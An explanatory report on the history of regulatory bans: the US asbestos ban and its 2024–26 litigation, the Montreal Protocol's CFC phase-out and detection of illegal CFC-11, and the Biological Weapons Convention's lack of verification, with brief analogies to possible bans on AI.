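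His complaint about substitutes was more persuasive. In a study commissioned by the EPA, researchers doubted whether safe replacement brakes would be available for cars designed around asbestos ones, and one researcher expected extra road deaths to outnumber the lives saved. The most likely substitute for asbestos pipe was PVC, and the EPA conceded that making it might carry a similar cancer risk. Before banning a product, an agency ought to know whether its substitutes will kill people. The court asked the EPA to respond when someone produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, but not to test every substitute.

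The court had less reason to assume that milder rules would work. When the EPA argued that contractors often ignored workplace limits, Smith answered that the agency must assume reasonable enforcement, and that the remedy for poor enforcement was better enforcement. Britain's experience gives little reason to believe this legal assumption. British asbestos deaths kept rising for decades after the 1931 dust rules, though many of the victims had worked in trades that the rules never covered.

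The court still allowed the EPA to ban future uses of asbestos and products that had already left the American market by July 1989. It sent the rest of the rule back for more work, which the agency never finished. Nakayama (1992) cites a report from the week after the decision in which environmentalists concluded that the Act was inadequate to control chemicals. Rothschild (2024) writes that the Act was long considered a dead letter.

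American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Lawsuits probably did more than regulators to cause this. The same court, the Fifth Circuit, had opened the way for them in 1973, when it ruled for an insulation worker who had sued the manufacturers.

### Canada's challenge at the World Trade Organization

Canada, a major exporter of white asbestos, had tried to influence the American case. The Fifth Circuit refused to hear a Canadian mining company and several Canadian unions because the Act protected only American interests. In 1998 Canada challenged France's asbestos ban, in force since January 1997, at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

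Canada argued that France treated asbestos products less favourably than similar products made with other fibres. It also argued that a ban was unnecessary because "controlled use", meaning careful handling under safety rules, would protect people well enough. In 2000 a WTO panel accepted the first argument, but held that an exception for measures necessary to protect health justified the ban.

The WTO's Appellate Body went further in France's favour in March 2001. It held that the panel should have considered the cancer risk when deciding whether the products were alike, and that Canada had not proved they were. It also upheld the panel's finding that the health exception covered the ban, and said France did not have to quantify the risk. Each member could choose its own level of health protection, and France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos disease. Controlled use was not a real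 alternative because nobody had shown that it would halt the spread, especially among building workers and people doing repairs at home.

Controlled use was much the same alternative that the Fifth Circuit had criticised the EPA for failing to examine. France won because it could set its own goal and reject any milder rule that fell short of it, whereas the EPA had to accept some risk and then prove that no milder rule would bring the danger down to that level. Better evidence on asbestos and its substitutes by 2001 also helped France, but the legal tests would have led to different outcomes even on identical evidence.

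### The amended Act and the rule of 2024

Congress rewrote the American test in 2016, in an amendment named after Senator Frank Lautenberg. The EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must regulate it by set deadlines, strictly enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. Congress also deleted the words "least burdensome". When it chooses a rule, the EPA still has to consider costs, at least one alternative rule and the availability of substitutes, and support its decision with substantial evidence.

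The first rule under the new process covered asbestos, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. In March 2024 the EPA published *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024), which bans the remaining commercial uses of white asbestos. The EPA says the main use was in eight plants that still made chlorine and caustic soda with asbestos diaphragms.

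The rule took effect at the end of May 2024. The dates in the table come mainly from Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Ban on Ongoing Uses of Asbestos* and a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

| Use of white asbestos | When the ban begins |
|---|---|
| Imports for chlorine plants | At once |
| Oilfield brake blocks, replacement vehicle brakes, other vehicle friction products and most gaskets | After six months |
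| Sheet gaskets in chemical plants | After two years |
| Sheet gaskets in titanium dioxide production | After five years |
| Diaphragms in existing chlorine plants | After five to twelve years |

Chemical plants may keep gaskets installed before the deadline. The rule does not cover the other five types of asbestos fibre or the asbestos already in buildings. Even so, it is much closer to a complete ban than anything the EPA had managed since 1991, and it was easier to write because few companies still used asbestos.

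### Reconsideration and litigation, 2025–26

According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026), the EPA began to reconsider the rule in 2025, after a change of government, but abandoned the effort that July. By then both industry and groups seeking stronger protections had challenged the rule in court, and the cases had ended up before the Fifth Circuit. Chemical manufacturers said that the ban went too far. The steelworkers' union wanted interim protection for more of the workers who handle gaskets, and health groups and firefighters wanted a wider ban.

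The industry's case weakened in May 2026, when Olin, the only chemical company to sue in its own name, withdrew. Rodgers (2026), in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*, reports that the trade associations also stopped arguing that the EPA had overestimated the risk, although they still disputed the ban at chemical plants.

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed every petition without deciding whether the rule was lawful. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, held that no petitioner had shown standing, a real injury that a court could remedy. The judges had raised the issue themselves a few days before the hearing; the EPA had not. The trade associations had addressed standing in one sentence of their opening brief and had not shown which companies were members. The union described thousands of exposed workers but named none. The firefighters cited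 data showing that their members have twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, but the court called the threatened harm conjecture. All of them filed more evidence after the hearing, but the court refused to consider it.

The ban therefore stands, but no court has approved it, and another Fifth Circuit decision suggests it might have struggled in court. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court struck down a similar EPA rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* explains that the judges required the agency to assess each use of the chemical separately and to account for protective equipment where there was evidence that workers wore it. They also found that the EPA had not seriously considered feasible alternatives to a ban. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride* adds that the judges criticised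 the agency for basing its short-term exposure limit on a single study of twelve people.

Congress had removed the phrase "least burdensome" from the law, but the court reached a similar result from the words that remained. It held that the word "unreasonable" allows for some risk, and that a ban needs substantial evidence that it is necessary. The court also declined to defer to the EPA on what "unreasonable" means, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves. An agency's ban must meet a test set by statute, and judges can make that test harder to meet without any change in the law.

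The asbestos rule has some protection from this ruling because it deals with particular uses, as the court now requires, and because the sixty-day period for petitioning against it ended in 2024. The EPA could still rewrite the rule, as it started to do in 2025. Campaigners want Congress to ban all six fibre types through the Alan Reinstein Ban Asbestos Now Act. The EPA would then no longer decide whether to ban asbestos, and a company that sued would have to show that the ban was unconstitutional. An AI developer challenging a ban passed by Congress would have to show the same.

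## Ozone-depleting chemicals: from a cap to a phase-out

Eleven years before its asbestos ban, the EPA used the same Act to ban most aerosol sprays that contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. That rule lasted. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, originally required its members to freeze their CFC use and then halve it, but within three years they had changed it to phase out CFCs in nearly every other use.

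Engineers at General Motors developed CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if the refrigerator leaked. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, plastic foam and air conditioners, and as solvents for cleaning circuit boards.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them drift through the lower atmosphere for decades. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* explains that once they reach the upper stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which releases the chlorine to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction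 removes it. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more cancer.

Ozone loss is much faster over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere (NOAA, 2026). Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

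### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In *Nature* in June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, hypothesized that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. They argued that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years because nothing near the ground would remove them, and that the chlorine they released high above would destroy the ozone there. They had not measured any loss of ozone.

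American consumers began to avoid aerosols before the government acted, and some manufacturers dropped CFCs voluntarily. The federal ban of 1978 covered aerosol uses that regulators considered inessential. These were easy to give up, because deodorant can be sprayed with butane or a hand pump instead. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. The European Community chose a weaker policy in 1980, cutting aerosol use by 30 per cent and capping the capacity of its CFC factories well above their actual output. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was back near its earlier peak.

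In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which recognised ozone depletion as a global problem, according to the UN's meteorological agency (WMO 2025). The convention required them to cooperate on research and monitoring, but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. NASA satellites showed that the thinning covered all of Antarctica. The lowest reading of the year fell from 194 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985.

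### What negotiators did not know in 1987

Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and one rival theory explained it by changes in air circulation and another by the solar cycle. They also had not agreed that ozone was falling anywhere else. Before the treaty talks began, the US National Academy of Sciences had repeatedly lowered its estimate of the eventual global ozone loss, from about 16 per cent in 1979 to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

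Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that delegates deliberately set the ozone hole aside because they could not explain it, and relied on the long-term forecasts instead. The hole probably had some influence, since it was in the news throughout the talks. But the treaty's terms support his account, because negotiators responding to an emergency would have wanted a larger or faster cut than 50 per cent over a decade.

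Better evidence came on the day of the signing, when a NASA aircraft flying into the hole from Chile recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply just where ozone dropped. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969 over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most of the people who would have to pay for a ban lived.

The governments had an estimate of what was at stake. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports an American government analysis that put the protocol's long-run benefit to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and its cost at $21 billion. The estimated benefit was about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. The EPA never had estimates this favorable for asbestos pipe. The Montreal figures depend on forecasts more than a century long, but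 the benefit exceeded the cost by so much that the figures could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

### The schedule and how it tightened

The 1987 protocol covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. It limited each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Inspectors could therefore check compliance by counting tonnes at a few factories and ports, without visiting millions of refrigerator owners. The protocol also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-11 counted as one tonne and a tonne of CFC-113 as 0.8. This let a country choose which of the five CFCs to cut first.

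Industrial countries had to limit their consumption of CFCs to its 1986 level from July 1989, to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. At London in 1990, the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a full phase-out by 2000. At Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the end date forward to 1996.

The United States consumed about 306,000 weighted tonnes in 1986. The table shows how much it was allowed to consume in later years under each version of the schedule.

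| Year | Montreal, 1987 (tonnes) | London, 1990 (tonnes) | Copenhagen, 1992 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 244,800 | 153,000 | 76,500 |
| 1996 | 244,800 | 153,000 | 0 |
| 1997 | 244,800 | 45,900 | 0 |
| 1999 | 153,000 | 45,900 | 0 |
| 2000 | 153,000 | 0 | 0 |

The parties could move this fast because the protocol separates adjustments from amendments. An amendment, which can add a new chemical, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical already on the list, and it binds every party six months after formal notice, with no new ratification. A two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment if it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest, although the parties have always reached consensus. A government that joined in 1988 to halve its CFC use was therefore later bound to end it. Few states would accept such a clause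 for a technology they valued highly, but this one was easier to accept because the first cuts were modest and any party could withdraw after a few years.

After 1996 a government could request an essential-use exemption from the final ban if a product was necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and had no feasible alternative. Most of the exempted CFCs went into asthma inhalers, and the parties reviewed requests until manufacturers had replaced the CFCs.

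The exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that a factory uses up in making other chemicals, has no end date. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape into the air. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

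### Outsiders and developing countries

A country that stayed out of the protocol could have attracted the CFC factories that others closed. The protocol therefore banned its parties from importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties, starting in 1990. It later banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties and imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that obeyed the limits could keep trading. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules were the main reason membership became nearly universal, because once most large markets had joined, staying out cost more than complying. A treaty that restricted AI chips would also need rules for trade with outsiders.

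Trade limits alone did not persuade China or India to join. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person, compared with about 1.3 in the United States. But it also let them increase their use to that level in the meantime. For China's population at the time, 0.3 kilograms per person came to about 320,000 tonnes, more than the American baseline. The grace period made it cheap for China to join, but if China had used its full allowance, it could have cancelled out the American cuts.

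China and India would not join without financial help, and in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it, and it covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* notes that three UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the work. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries later agreed to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, cut it by 50 per cent in 2005 and 85 per cent in 2007, and end it in 2010, with their average use in 1995–97 as the baseline. China's baseline was about 57,800 tonnes, which allowed it 28,900 in 2005 and 8,700 in 2007. In return for payments from the fund, China agreed to stop in mid-2007, more than two years early.

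The fund still operates, because developing countries are now replacing later generations of refrigerants. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the fund's budget for 2024–26 at a record $965 million, and cites an estimate by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion for the following three years. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office. Only $360 million of that is new money.

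### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It spent several years looking for alternatives, then wound down most of the search around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely and the alternatives looked expensive. That year it also helped found an industry alliance to oppose further regulation.

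In September 1986 the alliance and DuPont both announced that they would accept international limits on the growth of CFC production. American companies had a particular reason to want a treaty, because environmentalists had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, and a purely American rule would have left their European competitors unregulated. DuPont still opposed a ban. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel on ozone trends reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

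James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explain the change as business strategy. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, while a ban would create a market for more expensive replacements that few firms could make. On this account, the prospect of substitutes made the treaty possible. Some European officials suspected at the time that American companies already had replacements ready.

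Edward Parson disagrees in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). He found no secret stock of substitutes, and argues that industry began serious development only when it expected regulation. After 1987 the parties asked panels of engineers, many of them from companies that used CFCs, how quickly each use could end. The panels gave much more optimistic answers than any the producers had given, and governments tightened the schedule in response.

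The timing mostly supports Parson's view. Chemists had long known of HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and cars, but in 1987 nobody was producing it on a large scale and its toxicity testing was unfinished. The first commercial plants opened around 1990. Some of the best replacements came from companies that didn't produce CFCs. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent derived from citrus fruit, and other electronics firms found ways to skip the cleaning. Eugenie Dugoua, an economist, compared research on CFC substitutes with research on other industrial pollutants and found that patents and scientific articles on the substitutes increased sharply after the protocol.

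Maxwell and Briscoe are still right about DuPont's incentives, because a company that expects to sell the replacement has less reason to fight a ban, even if the replacement is years from sale. The match makers of 1908 needed only a licence to use a finished substitute. CFC producers had only a plausible substitute, so they still needed a reason to invest in it.

The replacement chemicals, HFCs, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which KT Press describes as a commitment to cut HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047.

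### Illegal CFC-11

The phase-out had some trouble in the 1990s. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States, where a federal tax had made the legal supply expensive. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and donor countries paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

In 2018, a more serious violation came to light that the treaty's reporting system had missed. Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked it, but that source was shrinking, so the amount in the air should have kept falling steadily. Stephen Montzka and colleagues, in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent.

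Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again, though a change in winds or faster demolition of old buildings could have produced part of this pattern. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

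Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency then went to Chinese foam factories, where managers told them that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. These interviews could not show how much of the global rise came from China. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated emissions from eastern China using air measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. They used weather models to trace where the air had been before it reached the instruments, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best explain the readings. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, give or take 3,000 tonnes, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei.

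That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, but few stations were close enough to other industrial areas to tell.

After China increased inspections and prosecuted some producers, emissions fell. Montzka's group reported in 2021 that global emissions were about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, down from an average of 69,000 in 2014–18. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported the same year that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The violation had lasted about six years. The treaty's only other evidence was its members' own figures, but scientists caught the violation because CFC-11 has no natural source and spreads through the whole atmosphere, where a few good instruments can measure it.

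The monitoring network still has gaps. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their meeting in November 2026, the parties agreed that new monitoring stations were important but could not settle how host countries would run them, and adopted no decision. They also failed to agree on measures against illegal trade. The atmosphere also contains more HFC-23, a greenhouse gas and by-product of refrigerant manufacture, than countries' reports can account for. The parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily.

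### Recovery

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the phase-out's effect because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. With the chemical levels of 2000, it would have been one to two million square miles larger. It was also shallower than the worst holes. Ozone over the South Pole fell to a low of 105 Dobson units, compared with the record low of 92 in 2006 (CIRES, *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, 2026).

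The chemicals themselves are a steadier measure. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by a third since about 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. It also cites the official 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the Antarctic recovery slightly later, in the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

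## Biological weapons: a ban on development without inspections

Scientists could detect illegal CFC-11 from thousands of kilometres away because every molecule comes from a factory. Biological weapons programmes are harder to detect because dangerous bacteria also occur in nature, and a laboratory can keep enough to start a programme in one freezer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans these weapons outright but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write and signed the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

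### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

An earlier treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned only the use of biological weapons in war. France had suggested a protocol on poison gas, according to *Primary Documents*, and Poland asked the conference to add bacteriological weapons. German agents had infected horses and mules during the First World War, but no modern army had used germs as weapons on any significant scale, so the ban on bacteriological weapons was nearly pre-emptive.

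*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2026) explains that the protocol belonged to the laws of war and did not limit what states could acquire or stockpile. Britain reserved the right to ignore it if an enemy did so first, and other governments made similar reservations. For these states, the protocol banned only first use. Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it before the Second World War, when its army killed thousands of people in China with plague and other diseases.

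The United States did not ratify the protocol before the war either. By the late 1960s it had a research laboratory in Maryland, a testing site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas that loaded germs into bombs and spray tanks (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). None of this violated the protocol.

### Nixon's renunciation

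On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

Nixon was under some political pressure. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near the Utah site after a nerve gas test, and other governments were criticising American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises a letter in which the American representative at the United Nations warned that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled.

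Officials also doubted that the weapons were much use to soldiers. Germs take days to make people ill, sunlight kills many of them, and a change of wind can blow them back over the army that released them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them if anyone attacked the country with germs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it made no sense for a rich country to pioneer a cheap weapon that many poorer countries could copy.

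The first and last of these reasons are compatible because biological weapons were a poor choice for a battlefield but a plausible way to attack a city, so their spread was still a threat. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that an aircraft could infect people across a very large area. A country that already had nuclear weapons therefore gained more from a general ban than from keeping its own biological weapons.

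Britain proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons first and leave chemical weapons for later. The Soviet Union wanted to ban both together but gave way in 1971. The convention's preamble describes the agreement as "a first possible step" towards a ban on chemical weapons. The convention entered into force in March 1975. By then the US Army had destroyed its stocks of biological weapons, so joining required the United States to give up almost nothing more.

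Even a government that meant to comply had trouble making its own officials obey. In 1975 a Senate inquiry found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order. The convention gave its members nine months to destroy their stocks, and the heads of all US federal departments and agencies certified that they were in compliance on the last day.

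### The general purpose criterion

In Article I of the convention, each state promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The convention uses this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, instead of a list of forbidden germs. A second clause bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

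Under this test, a hospital may keep a culture of the anthrax bacterium to diagnose patients. A vaccine maker may grow hundreds of litres of a weakened strain, because it can show how many doses it intends to make. A defence laboratory may turn a lethal strain into a fine spray to find out whether vaccinated monkeys survive, which takes a few grams at most. But no vaccine trial could justify a warehouse full of dried spores. Even a single gram breaks the rule if a government keeps it to kill someone. A bomb designed to scatter the spores falls under the second clause even when it is empty.

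This wording covers even germs that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, but it is hard to enforce. A British factory inspector could have a chemist test a match to find out whether it was illegal, but an inspector who tests a sample of anthrax learns little about what its owner plans to do with it.

Some defensive work is also hard to classify. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small production plant from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials considered the work lawful because its purpose was defence. Critics pointed out that the clause on weapons, unlike the clause on germs, has no exception for protective purposes. The critics' reading is closer to the text, but both sides had to argue about intentions.

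### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the convention, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly employed tens of thousands of people on weapons research and production. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in several months of wartime production.

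In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. The government blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because livestock in the region caught the disease. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s, but he could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

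The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept notes and tissue samples. Meselson and colleagues combined these with interviews and dates on gravestones. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) they identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and mapped where each had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before the first people fell ill.

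Cases caused by contaminated meat would not have lined up with the wind, so the study established that the anthrax came from the laboratory. It could not show whether the laboratory had broken the convention, because the researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had leaked, and a defensive laboratory could lawfully have held that much.

Better evidence of the violation came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it. That year Russia declared to the United Nations that the offensive programme had continued until March 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect. Russia then agreed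 to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down within a few years over access to Russian military sites. The American government maintains that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Members had little recourse under the convention while the violation was going on. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States raised its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980 but never made a formal complaint.

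Inspections might also have reassured the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. He had a motive to excuse his own work, but a government that cannot check on a rival does have some reason to suspect it of cheating, and an excuse to cheat as well.

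### The failure of the verification protocol

From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's (1997) draft would have given every state sixty days to send an initial declaration to a new organisation. The negotiators had not yet agreed on the organisation, the deadline or even the word "verification", so the draft put all three in square brackets.

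In 2001 the chairman produced a compromise text of about two hundred pages, and that July the United States rejected it and any further work on that approach. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat, because the tanks that grow vaccine can also grow anthrax and a plant can be cleaned before a visit. They also expected the visits to expose commercial secrets and the country's biological defences. Many other governments, including close American allies, accepted that the protocol would miss some violations but thought it would make cheating harder and riskier.

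Iraq offers some evidence for both views. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had far more power there than the protocol would have provided, and it still took them four years to make Iraq admit to producing biological weapons. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Inspectors can therefore find a large programme by comparing purchases with peaceful needs, but this method would miss a small one. Proposals to verify an AI ban by counting specialised chips rely on similar reasoning.

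### The talks in 2026

The members did not return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers "possible legally-binding measures". Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings for twenty years, reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the United States questioned that phrase again in August 2026. India wanted any verification to apply equally to every member. Iran and Russia had objected to other parts of the text in earlier sessions.

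Delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, formally or informally, by the end of that session. On verification, the draft only proposes another working group to discuss a system, so agreement on most of the text does not mean that states are close to having one. The parts nearest to completion would create a panel of scientific advisers and a system of aid for peaceful biology. Export controls remain one of the hardest subjects. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to materials and equipment and states that want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

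The working group decides by consensus, so one government can block the whole text, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its schedule by a two-thirds vote. The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggested the Geneva Protocol, because investigations of alleged use would fall within its scope.

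### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, also has a general purpose criterion, but it adds quantity limits and inspections. A member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, and only for research, medicine or protection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check what members declare.

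| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports, which many members do not send | Compulsory |
| Routine inspections | None | Military sites and chemical plants |
| Existing stocks | Each state destroys its own within nine months | Inspectors verify the destruction |
| Suspected violation | Complaint to the Security Council | Any member can request an inspection at short notice |

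Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of them. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline.

Inspectors have had less success with chemical weapons that governments did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined. No member has requested a short-notice inspection of another, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

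Governments accepted inspections for chemical weapons partly because these are easier to monitor. An army needs tonnes of chemicals, made in large plants from ingredients that suppliers can track, whereas a state can grow a stock of bacteria from a single vial. Military value probably mattered too. Generals regarded gas as a usable weapon and would not give it up without proof that their enemies had done the same. Most of them saw little military use for germs, so governments could easily sign the 1972 ban and had little reason to pay for enforcing it.

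### Criminal law

The Biological Weapons Convention binds only states, so Article IV requires each member to prohibit the banned activities within its territory. Britain passed its law in 1974. The American law, the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, came fifteen years after the Senate approved the treaty. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to help a foreign state do so. In 1995 a jury in Minnesota convicted two members of an anti-government group who had kept ricin, a poison made from castor beans.

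Prosecutors had to prove that the owner wanted a weapon, which was often difficult. Also in 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using a nonexistent laboratory's letterhead. Possessing plague was not a crime in itself, so prosecutors convicted him of fraud. Congress then regulated transfers of dangerous germs. In 2001 it applied to individuals much the same test that Article I applies to states, by creating a lesser offence of possessing germs of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes do not reasonably justify.

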